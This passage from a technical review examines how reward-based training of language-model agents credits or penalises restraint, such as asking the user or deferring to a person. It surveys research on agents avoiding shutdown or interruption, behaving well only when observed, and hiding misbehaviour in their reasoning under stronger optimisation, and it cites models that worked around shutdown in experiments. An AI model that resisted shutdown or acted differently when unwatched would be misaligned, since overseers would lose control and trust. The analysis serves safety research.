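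If eight runs list the same database table and seven delete it while one asks, the local group contains the right comparison. A question from an agent that seldom asks is also likely to be surprising, so GACA would rely heavily on that group. The local comparison removes the noise from mistakes made elsewhere in the runs, but it gives the results in the table above, including the −2.65 when the method divides by the standard deviation (as GACA does in ALFWorld but not in WebShop). It also discounts later rewards, which counts against a question that adds steps, and it matches runs by observation, which can group runs with different histories. For example, one agent may have copied the database table before listing it, and its deletion would look the same as a reckless one.

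In Self-Credit, a method by Yin and colleagues, the agent periodically summarises its work to save memory and cites the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence. The trainer then looks for similar turns in the other attempts at the same task. It multiplies the cited turn's advantage by a larger weight if such turns appear only in successes, and strengthens the penalty if they appear only in failures. A turn cited in both gets no extra weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

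Self-Credit could speed up learning to ask about requirements, because a question whose answer shaped the solution is the kind of turn an agent would cite. It is less useful when asking causes the task to fail, because its weights are all positive and can enlarge a penalty or a reward but never turn one into the other. A question in a failed run therefore still becomes less likely. So does an abstention given as the final answer, because the method leaves final answers out of the comparison and they keep the penalty of the whole run.

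### Redistributing a score leaves the harm out

Some credit methods only divide a run's reward among its steps. If a run scored 0 because the agent stopped to ask, its step rewards still add up to 0, and if a run passed by deleting needed data, they still add up to 1. Every policy's average reward stays the same, and so does the policy that training would favour if it ran indefinitely. Redistribution can make learning faster and less noisy, which helps training credit a good question among dozens of routine steps, but it can't penalise a harm that the score left out.

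Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a related result in 1999 about extra rewards along the way, known as reward shaping. They assign each state a number, its potential Φ, and pay the agent for every change in it:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. Over a whole run the payments cancel except for the first and last potentials. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every attempt at the task. The best policy therefore stays the best. They also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form can change the best policy in some environment.

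Suppose a developer gives a potential of 0.3 to every state in which the user has just answered a question, and ignores discounting. The agent gains 0.3 when it gets its answer and loses the same amount by the end of the run. The bonus may lead it to try asking earlier in training, but it can't make asking worthwhile if the outcome score doesn't.

SCALE, a modern example from *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026), trains a critic to predict at each step whether the task will eventually succeed. The credit for a step starts from the change in that prediction, and the changes add up to the final outcome minus the first prediction. If the prediction starts at 0.7 and the run fails because nobody answered the agent's question, the changes add up to −0.7. A critic that has learned how such runs end will assign most of that loss to the step where the agent asked. If the scoring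 rule ignores harm, more accurate credit assignment would therefore train the agent more efficiently not to ask.

Such accuracy may be hard to get. Before building SCALE, its developers sampled alternative actions from the same point, finished the task several times after each, and checked whether an ordinary critic ranked the actions correctly. The critic's rankings were close to random for decisions far from the end of the run, and an agent should often ask about a table early in the run.

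The newer methods do not all preserve the total.

| Method | How it credits a step | Do the credits add up to the run's result? |
|---|---|---|
| SCAR, a method for chains of reasoning that Zhang surveys | The step's average contribution over all possible orderings of the steps (its Shapley value) | Yes |
| Change in predicted success (the basis of SCALE) | How much the step raised or lowered the prediction | Yes, less the first prediction |
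| HCAPO | Adds a hindsight term and cancels negative terms in successful runs | No |
| GACA | Mixes two comparisons with a different weight at each step | No |
| Self-Credit | Multiplies the advantage of cited turns | No, but the sign stays the same |

If the total changes, training may favour a different policy. HCAPO and Self-Credit, for example, also use the model's own assessment of which steps mattered. But HCAPO, Self-Credit and GACA all start from the rewards that the runs received (GACA also deducts a little for invalid actions), so if the scoring rule did not account for the missing orders, the calculation does not either.

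Light and colleagues' own method avoids that limit because it does not use rewards in the update. The agent writes an explanation of what went right or wrong in a finished run, and the trainer fits the model to the explanation alone. After ten updates, 32.41% of correct turns had become more likely, compared with 21.21% of incorrect ones, a clearer separation than GRPO's. The agent could criticise a reckless deletion in its explanation even after the test passed, but it would have to recognise the danger from the record. Their experiments measured how many software problems the agent solved, not how careful it was.

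### When outcome credit turns against action

Outcome rewards can favour doing less. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The paper's training method, a common variant of GRPO, repeats a run's reward for every turn before averaging, so runs with more turns count for more. If failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, the combined credit for tool calls is negative, even when most runs succeed.

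For example, suppose six successful runs take two turns each with 100 tool tokens a turn, and two failed runs take four turns each with 150. Twelve of the twenty turns are in successful runs, so the mean reward per turn is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Every token in a successful run has an advantage of +0.82, and every token in a failed run has −1.22. Each group has 1,200 tool tokens, so the advantages over all tool tokens sum to about −490. On balance, the update makes the sampled tool calls less likely, even though three quarters of the runs succeeded.

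Two other effects add to this. Averaging the training objective over tokens gives longer runs more weight, and failed runs are often longer. In the paper's measurements, this weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches. Agents also tend to retry after a tool call fails, and retries are more frequent in runs that end in failure. Each retry in a failed run receives the run's penalty, even if it worked and the mistake came later. During training, a 3-billion-parameter model improved at first, then fell below a version trained without tools. It kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully.

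The paper proposes transition-aware credit assignment (TACA) as a remedy. When the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, one component raises the advantage of all those tokens just enough to bring the average to zero. Another adjusts the credit given to tokens that open a tool call or an answer, based on whether attempts that used tools earned a higher or lower mean reward than attempts that answered directly. A third trains the model again on tool calls from earlier successful attempts. TACA raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.63% to 33.24%. The other models tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters, gained less.

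Using tools less does not by itself make an agent more careful. The penalty on tool use applies to reading a file or checking for a backup as much as to deleting something, and an agent that avoids checks could become more reckless. *My FAULT* (2026) found that valid actions that did nothing rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of steps under GRPO, but fell from 3.0% to 1.7% under its own method, which penalises steps it diagnoses as faulty. These actions are wasted turns rather than decisions to hold back, and each figure comes from a single training run.

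TACA's comparison of tool use with direct answers could be adapted to restraint by comparing attempts that asked with attempts that went ahead. TACA shrinks the adjustment when either side has few attempts and makes none when a side is empty, which would usually happen with an agent that hardly ever asks. In a group of seven deletions and one question, the comparison would also favor the wrong action 93% of the time, because deletion scores higher whenever none of the deletions causes a loss. Raising the credit for all the question tokens so that their average is not negative, as TACA does for tool calls, would protect asking regardless of the results, but it would also protect needless questions.

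### Going back to the decision

The most direct way to measure an action's value is to return to the point where the agent chose it, take a different action and compare the results. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) applies this to software agents. It selects some decisions in a finished run, restores the container to its state before each one, samples a different action and lets the agent finish from there. The credit for the original action is the reward of the real run minus the reward of the replayed one. Unselected steps keep the ordinary group advantage. At least one method, CIGAsk, uses a counterfactual reward specifically for questions.

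According to Zhang, such a comparison measures a real effect only if both branches start from the same full state, including whatever the agent can't see, and then continue under the same policy, scoring rule and time limit. The result also depends on which alternative is compared, so "better than deleting" and "better than doing nothing" are different quantities.

Text records alone cannot replace a restored state. Zhang proves this with a small example in which a hidden coin toss determines the agent's action and every recorded run earns a reward of 1. The same records could come from a world where the action taken on heads raises the average reward by a half compared with the action taken on tails, or from one where it lowers the average by a half. It may therefore be impossible to tell from a log of safe, successful runs even whether caution helped or hurt.

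Replaying takes a lot of computation. Zhang cites a software-repair set-up in which runs averaged about 64 turns. Replaying every turn of such a run once, with the average replay covering half of it, would take as much computation as about 32 further runs, and one replay gives only a noisy estimate. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) therefore predicts a credit for every decision and replays only a sample within a fixed budget, chosen partly by how uncertain the predictions are. For each sampled decision, it runs both the original action and an alternative from the restored state, with the same frozen agent finishing both branches. It then uses the differences between the branches' outcomes to correct the predictions.

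Restoring a state also keeps its hidden facts the same. If the task's author decided that somebody needs the table, every replay of the deletion loses 10, and the advantage of asking is obvious at once. If nobody needs it, replays will never reveal a danger. The one-in-a-hundred risk therefore depends on how many tasks contain a needed table, which the developer controls. The developer could make the table needed in half the tasks and cut the penalty from 10 to 0.2. Deletion would still earn 0.9 on average, but the standard deviation of its reward would fall from about 1 to 0.1, and 16 deletions would give as clear a signal as 1,600 did before. A simpler option is for the scoring rule to subtract 0.1 for every deletion, whether or not it does damage. Both methods require somebody to estimate the real risk first.

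The method breaks down outside a container. Web pages change between visits, services fail at random, and a user who has answered a question can't forget having been asked. An email, a payment or a deleted backup can't be restored for a second try, and testing the dangerous branch would mean causing the harm. The alternative is to use a model of the environment to estimate what would have happened. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) generates counterfactual reports for agents that control physical systems, describing what would have followed from a different instruction. It can reproduce the agent's side of the exchange faithfully because the agent is a known program, but it can only approximate the environment. If the model doesn't include the loss of the orders, the agent can't get credit for preventing it.

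### Penalties measured against doing nothing

Side-effect penalties lower an agent's reward for making a risky change, without waiting for damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to penalise departures from a reference, often what would have happened had the agent done nothing. This gives restraint an advantage even when nothing goes wrong, because the agent receives a penalty every time it takes a risky action.

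Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It asks which states of the world the agent has made harder to get back to:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\{\text{reach}(b,x) - \text{reach}(s,x),\,0\}$$

Here s is the current state, b is the state that inaction would have produced, and S is the set of all states. The value reach(y,x) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when it takes fewer steps to get from y to x. Deleting the only copy of the table makes every state that contains the old orders unreachable, so the penalty is large. The penalty for renaming the table is small, since one command undoes it.

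Alexander Turner and colleagues measure lost abilities instead, in attainable utility preservation (2020). They give the agent a set of extra goals. Before each action, they compare how well the agent could pursue each goal after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the total size of these differences. If one goal were to print last year's orders, deletion would reduce the value the agent could achieve on that goal to zero. In small grid worlds, even randomly chosen goals were enough to discourage several kinds of damage.

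Both methods depend on the reference, and every choice of reference has known faults. If the reference is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things, including a user who wants to delete the table. If the reference is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing its own good work. Suppose a scheduled job is about to erase the orders and the agent earns its reward by cancelling the job. Without the agent the orders would be gone, so deleting them afterwards brings the world closer to the reference. Comparing each step only with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but an agent that schedules a deletion is then not penalized for it unless the penalty at the scheduling step accounts for effects that far ahead.

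Inaction is also not always safe, since stopping halfway through moving a database can leave it worse than finishing or never starting. The penalties also don't account for what people value. Reachability penalties treat the loss of a worthless test table much like the loss of customer records, which encourages agents to defer too often. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in ability, so it can discourage making a useful backup. A formula that sums over every state of the world can't be calculated exactly for a real computer system, although *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points to earlier work that learns which actions are reversible from the order in which observations usually occur.

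A penalty that is too strong teaches the agent to do nothing, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the inaction trap. In its experiments, training on a penalty without any outcome reward reduced task success to zero on every random seed. The paper recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal, penalising actions but never inaction, and adding credit for the compliant alternative. Without that credit, learning was slower and less stable, but the credit has no effect if the agent never tries the alternative. *Small agents should know what their tools do* ran into the same limit when it trained agents on negative examples. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of its variants learned to ask.

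*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also mentions a reference point that Vanessa Kosoy suggested in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a person. If the table agent were measured this way, asking would score zero by definition and deletion would average −0.05. Asking would therefore correctly score higher on average, but 99 deletions in every 100 would still earn +0.05.

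## Theories of whether reward teaches agents to avoid being paused

A person can also stop an agent by pausing its run, refusing an approval or switching it off. If stopped runs score badly, the agent may learn to avoid whatever led the person to step in, including being open about its plans. Much of the theory on this question predates language-model agents and describes simpler agents.

### How an interruption biases learning

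*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot goes out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one choice, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in. The designers specified the reward correctly and never wanted the robot to avoid outdoor work. The bias arises because the robot learns from the person's intervention as if it were part of the task.

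"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. After the operator presses the button, the agent switches to a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still, with probability θ, and otherwise carries on as usual. θ rises towards 1 over time but starts lower, because an agent that always has to stop in some situation can never learn what it could have earned there. An agent is safely interruptible if the bias that interruptions introduce into its learning disappears in the long run, so that its own policy chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

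Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are older algorithms that keep an estimate, Q(s,a), of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, each algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

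Here γ is the discount factor and a_next is the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the robot has gone outside, it is raining, and the operator forces it to shut down. Sarsa uses the value of that forced action, so half the time it counts going outside as worth nothing. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, which is still to carry a box. Being shut down does not lower that value, because the robot revises its estimate for carrying a box only when it carries one.

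Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite environment if the agent keeps exploring, and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, entering a certain state would be worth 2 without interruptions, but is worth at most 1.75 when the operator intervenes there at least half the time. Staying away is worth 1.8, so Sarsa, which learns the interrupted value, stays away. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, when the operator intervenes, its update uses an action drawn from the agent's usual policy in place of the forced one.

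The Q-learning robot will keep going out in the rain and earn 0.5 on average, even though it could earn 0.6 indoors. The property also gives an agent no reason to seek an interruption, so it would not teach the agent to ask for approval.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily have this property. GRPO is such a method, and like Sarsa it learns from what actually happened. Suppose that in eight attempts at the database task, four announce the planned deletion and four delete the table without announcing it. A reviewer pauses two of the announcing runs, which score 0, and the other six pass and score 1. The mean is 0.75. The announcing runs average 0.25 below it and the silent runs 0.25 above, so the update makes announcements less likely.

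Discarding the paused runs would not cleanly solve this, because the only announced deletions left would be those the reviewer thought harmless, and deletion would look safer than it is. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. Letting the paused run finish in a copy of the container and scoring that result would be closer to their fix to Sarsa, but the agent would then learn nothing from the reviewer's objection.

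### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from the idea that a person's objection to a robot's action is evidence about what the person wants. In their game, a robot can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise value to the person but is uncertain of U, the action's value to them. The person knows U and, if rational, allows the action only when U is positive.

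Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain from deferring is 4. In general, with a rational person, the gain is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

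which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. The second quantity is the expected harm the person prevents, and it is what counts when the robot would otherwise act. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both signs of U are possible.

If the reward instead counts only task completion, acting earns 10 whether or not the person wanted the action. Deferring still earns 6 on average, because the person blocks the action 40% of the time and the robot gets nothing for the harm avoided. Deferring therefore earns 4 less than acting, where before it earned 4 more. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities that the action is good.

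| Chance the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring | Gain if only completion counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | +4 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the general reason, which is that a decision unrelated to the robot's reward is like a random failure. Deferring to the person is then worth a weighted average of the value of acting and 0, the value of not acting, and this can't exceed the better of the two. They also show that when the robot is certain of its reward, deferring is optimal only if the person always makes the decision that maximizes that reward. A robot rewarded for completion is certain in this sense, and by its reward every refusal is a mistake.

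The game assumes that the robot already has the right goal, so it does not show that training will produce one. It does suggest that the score would have to measure each run's value to the user, including the −10s for harmful outcomes. With that score, runs that asked a well-informed simulated user would average 6 and runs that went ahead would average 2, so GRPO would reinforce asking.

### Mistaken overseers and mistaken rewards

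Deferring to someone who is often wrong can be worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. In the numerical example, suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the action is good with probability 0.9, e has to be below 0.1. When gains and losses are equal, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be if it acted, so a more capable agent has less reason to defer to the same person.

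The original paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls these assumptions unrealistic and objects that the analysis does not treat the person as a full player. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person signals a preference, from which the robot estimates what the person values. The paper proves that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences, and even an uncertain robot may still disable the switch.

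The robot's uncertainty also has to be accurate. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6 but the robot believes the probability is 0.99. It expects to gain only 0.1 by asking, so if asking lowers its reward by 0.2, it acts without asking. On average, it then does 3.8 worse than if it had asked. If every reward function it considers possible gives the customers' data no value, it will treat a refusal as the person's error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such misspecification to future work. They also note that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

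Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the original paper's simulations, adding uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced its value to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. This over-deferral would be a particular problem for a language-model agent that can run almost any command.

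### Shutdown in situations that training did not cover

Theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues concern agents that behave optimally. Such agents tend to avoid states they can never leave, because those states rule out every other option (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the argument to agents that learn their goals in training, which may face their first serious shutdown request in a situation that never arose there. They assume that the agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards it received. Under what they call simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent given the choice in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown.

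Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the premises. The agent maximises its total reward over time and discounts later rewards only slightly. Its learned reward function leads to the best behaviour in every state it visited in training, but training doesn't constrain the rewards it assigns to unvisited states. All reward functions that fit the training data are equally likely. In the new situation, shutting down leads to a state the agent can't leave, and its other actions lead to unvisited states, including some it can keep returning to.

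The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a learned reward function gives 0.9 per step for being shut down and 0.4 for a state the agent can keep revisiting, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two numbers gives another function, under which the agent stays on. Both functions fit the training data equally well, so by assumption they are equally likely, and shutdown has at most about an even chance of being the best choice. With nine such alternatives instead of one, the maximum chance falls to about one in ten.

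Thorstad rejects the premise that all these functions are equally likely. He assumes that current models learn general features of situations and use them reliably in new ones. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because albino snakes are new to it. Likewise, it may infer from experience that it should honour a shutdown request, especially an urgent one with good reasons. He adds that a request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, much as in the off-switch game. That helps only if the agent cares somewhat about what people want, and he argues that those who expect it not to care must defend that assumption.

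Thorstad's objection is strong against the theorem as a prediction about language models, which do carry lessons from one situation to another. But if training includes pauses and scores paused runs as failures, the goals that fit the training data already favour avoiding pauses, and an agent that generalises well will take that habit into new situations. He accepts that training may provide too little experience of shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety.

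Neither argument settles what actual agents do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic, and that it is still unknown whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It also cites Turner's own warning that trained policies do not necessarily optimise reward. Some current models have worked around a shutdown in experiments, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed much of that behaviour.

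### Learning a rule of conduct from experience

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how much experience it takes to learn restraint and how easily later training undoes it. A population of copies of one agent faces the same situation in each generation. Each copy chooses between a task action, such as sending a document, and a conduct action, such as withholding it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took that action multiply, and the others disappear.

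Suppose the environment rewards the task action 80% of the time and the conduct action the other 20%. A single copy does best by always taking the task action, but a population in which every copy does this dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest when 80% of copies take the task action and 20% take the conduct action, even though each copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time. In a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that rewards only completed tasks, the conduct action is never rewarded, so selection favours copies that always pursue the task.

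An agent doesn't know these frequencies in advance. In the paper's learned policy, it estimates them by counting, and takes the task action with probability

$$f = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

where n is the number of times it has met the situation and k the number of times the environment rewarded the task action there. The constants α and β set its disposition before any experience. If people never reward the task action in a situation, k stays at 0 and the probability of a violation is α/(α + β + n). With α and β both 1, that is 0.5 at the start, 0.1 after 8 encounters and 0.01 after 98.

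The probability of breaking the rule falls towards zero but never reaches it. In the paper's simulation, it was near 0.007 after roughly 139 encounters with each situation. An agent that stopped learning then and met the same situation 100 more times would have about an even chance of breaking the rule at least once. An agent that kept learning would also break it eventually, because the probabilities shrink only about as fast as 1/n, so their sum has no upper limit.

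Task-only training afterwards pushes the probability back up. By the same formula, 15 task-only encounters raise it from 0.007 to about 0.10, but reaching 0.5 takes 139. Brennan and colleagues point out that violations can therefore return well before the agent's usual behaviour changes. An agent with finite memory is even more vulnerable. A developer who trained an agent to ask and then continued with pass-or-fail tasks could lose much of the benefit.

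Brennan and colleagues treat a built-in prohibition as the limit of an increasingly strong initial disposition. As β grows with α fixed, the probability of a violation before the agent has any experience approaches zero, and in the limit later training can't raise it. But the agent also becomes slower to correct a mistaken rule, and with a full prohibition it never does. The table applies the formula with α = 1 to a rule people always uphold and to a mistaken rule, where they always reward the task action.

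| Initial disposition | Takes the task action at first | After 139 encounters, sound rule | After 139 encounters, mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 50% | 0.7% | 99% |
| β = 99 | 1% | 0.4% | 59% |
| β = 999 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 12% |
| Prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A prohibition therefore suits cases where a single violation would be disastrous and the designer can define violations in advance. "Never delete a table" would fail this test because some tables are worthless, but "never delete the only copy of a production database without approval" might pass.

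The model describes GRPO only loosely. GRPO lowers the probability of unsuccessful behaviour instead of eliminating every copy that fails, so it does not generally lead an agent to match the reward frequencies. If an agent can't tell which 20% of cases call for restraint, a policy that maximises average reward completes the task every time. The paper's experiments use small neural networks and do not establish that deployed language models learn the same way. The model also assumes that the environment rewards proper conduct whenever people would want it, including when nobody is watching.

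### Rules that hold only under observation

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn's *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training cannot meet this condition, because an agent trained by reward learns a rule as a price, so that "do not do X" becomes "doing X costs something if somebody notices". In the earlier example, with a penalty of 10 for harm and 0.5 for asking, deleting had a higher expected reward than asking only when the risk of harm was below 5%. If the harm penalty applies only when the grader notices, deleting data that somebody certainly needs has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 5%. An agent that can tell when nobody will check gets the most reward by asking when observed and deleting otherwise.

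The formal argument compares an agent that always follows a rule with one that follows it only when its behaviour might be scored. An example of the second is an email agent that keeps private messages private while people review its traffic, but forwards some after the review stops to rescue a stalled negotiation. If the two agents behave identically in every scored run, any training objective computed from those runs produces the same value and the same updates for both. Hidden tests do not solve this, because the developer scores them too, so they only add another kind of scored run to training.

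The argument matters for safety if agents in use do some unscored work and can recognise it better than chance. Baum and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic, since constant scoring is expensive and models are getting better at recognising tests. The training data do not determine whether an agent learns to comply always or only when it expects to be scored. A tendency to learn simple rules would favour the first outcome, while a tendency to reuse existing abilities would favour the second, and Baum and colleagues do not take a side. The argument therefore shows only that good behaviour under scoring does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

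Baum and colleagues also make the stronger claim that repeated training removes the violations someone caught and keeps the rest, because developers find failures, add them to their tests and retrain. If half of an agent's reckless deletions leave a trace that the grader checks, penalties will discourage those, while the others will still earn full reward. They cite an experiment in which penalising misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning helped at first, but under stronger optimisation the model kept misbehaving and stopped revealing it.

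A reward for asking could teach an agent to ask only when a simulated user and a grader are present. The agent may also influence how closely people watch it, for instance by choosing a tool that keeps no log, whereas asking draws a person's attention to the action in doubt. A developer can weaken the incentive to behave well only when watched by thoroughly checking the final state of the container and by auditing real use in ways the agent can't predict. If the agent can't tell which work is audited, following the rule whenever someone might be watching means always following it. Baum and colleagues reply that relying on this is a bet that the model will remain unable to tell the difference.

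They propose enforcing the most serious rules by removing the agent's option to break them. The database agent could lack permission to delete tables, with a separate program enforcing the restriction. They want that program to follow explicit rules that people can verify, because a capable agent could learn the weaknesses of a trained monitor. They concede that such controls reduce performance and are hard to apply to rules that need case-by-case interpretation, such as those against misleading framing. The restriction also leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent trains with deletions blocked and still earns 1 only when the test passes, any way around the block that passes the test will earn full reward.

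## How often training tasks and benchmarks can reward restraint

Rewards can teach an agent restraint only if some training tasks call for it and the grader scores restrained attempts above the others. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 partly describe how developers choose their tasks, and several audits examine what public graders accept.

### How developers build and filter tasks

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts pass or all fail, so developers look for tasks that a model passes only some of the time. Meituan, a Chinese company, says in *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) that it selects tasks that are neither trivially solvable nor prohibitively hard. If a developer judges difficulty by how often a model passes, an impossible task looks the same as one that is too hard, and the filter drops both. It would drop a request to fix a file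 that doesn't exist, even though stopping and reporting the problem is a natural response to that request. The filter would keep the task if the grader accepted a justified refusal, because some attempts could then pass. Some researchers add unanswerable tasks for this reason.

Good tasks for tool use are scarce, so developers generate them. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier Meituan model, describes separate model-driven programs that pick a set of tools, write tasks that need them, invent users and check the quality of the results. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes an agent that serves a simulated user by changing a database. Its pipeline keeps a run as training data only if the database ends in the same state as a reference solution, so a run in which the agent declined to act is kept only if the reference leaves the data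 unchanged. The pipeline also keeps runs in which a tool call returned an error, so the model can learn to recover from errors and continue.

Advice on building benchmarks has a similar effect. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend an oracle solver, a program that completes each task automatically to show that the task works. A task that should end in a refusal passes this check only if the task's author wrote the refusal into the solution.

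Ambiguous tasks are also less common in benchmarks than in real work. Longer task descriptions leave an agent less to ask about. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median description length of 390 characters for the company's own benchmark, which it draws from its engineers' real sessions, and medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks it examined.

Developers do not seem to publish how many of their training tasks call for restraint. Cursor says its training tasks reflect the most common uses of its product and shows a chart of their categories, but the text doesn't say what share should end in a question, a refusal or a smaller change. Cursor does test some forms of restraint separately, by checking how its model handles ambiguous prompts, interruptions, and questions it should answer without editing code.

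### Training without a user

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 forum post, tries to explain why models cheat on tests and break into systems during tasks. It imagines a coding agent that has tried every legitimate fix it knows. The agent can report that it is stuck or try to fool the grader. If the environment has no user to report to, reporting never earns a reward, and training can reinforce only continued work on the task. After many such environments, the agent may learn never to stop, and as it becomes more capable, it can exploit smaller weaknesses in the grader.

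According to the post, adding tasks in which a file or repository is missing, and rewarding the agent for saying so, may not teach it to report problems late in a long run. Such tasks are usually short. If no training task turns out to be impossible after, say, ten million tokens of work, the agent can learn that reporting is rewarded early in a run and never late. Even an agent that at first also reported problems in long tasks would lose the habit, because it would get no reward for reporting there.

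The post also points out that a good engineer can respond to a manager's request in many ways, such as warning that it is a bad idea, asking a list of questions, or delivering finished work with one small change. Many companies build training environments, and their simulated users may disagree about which of these responses deserves a reward. An agent that can't find a consistent rule earns the most reward by recognising each company's environment and behaving accordingly or, if it can't, by pressing on with the task.

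The post presents all this as guesswork and says it has no direct evidence that simulated users are careless or inconsistent. Its argument about missing users is stronger, because under pass-or-fail grading a report scores the same as a failed attempt, so it never has a positive advantage.

A length penalty can reward restraint even when every attempt fails. Suppose all eight attempts fail and each step subtracts 0.005 from the reward. Seven attempts run for 40 steps and score −0.20, while one reports the problem after 10 steps and scores −0.05. The report is then 0.13 above the mean, so training makes it more likely. But the penalty depends only on length, so a false claim of success after 10 steps would gain just as much.

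Other additions to the reward discourage stopping. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a software-repair agent with a score of 1 for a patch that passes the tests, 0 for one that fails them, and −0.2 for a run that ends without a patch. The penalty was meant to distinguish producing no patch from producing a wrong one. Suppose a bug can't be fixed, and fifteen attempts submit useless patches while a sixteenth explains the problem instead. Under pass-or-fail grading, all sixteen would score 0 and the agent would learn nothing from them. With the penalty, the explanation scores 0.19 below the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −3.87.

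The lack of a user also matters when a request is incomplete. The forum post cites an OpenAI audit of some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a vetted version of SWE-bench. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. It would be sensible for the agent to ask about the missing details, but the benchmark has no user to answer. Cleaning up such tasks makes the grading fairer, but it also removes cases where an agent could have learned to ask.

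### What a simulated user changes

When a task includes a simulated user, an agent that lacks a detail can ask for it and still pass, so outcome rewards can reinforce asking, as in the earlier example of the missing date format. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, a language model plays the customer while the agent reads and changes a database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, in which a written policy states which changes the agent may make and under what conditions.

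Reporting that a task can't be done is harder to reward. In the environment-scaling pipeline, the conversation continues until the simulated user considers the task complete, and the final database then has to match the reference. The agent can tell the user that the task can't be done, but this counts as success only if the task's author expected the database to stay the same.

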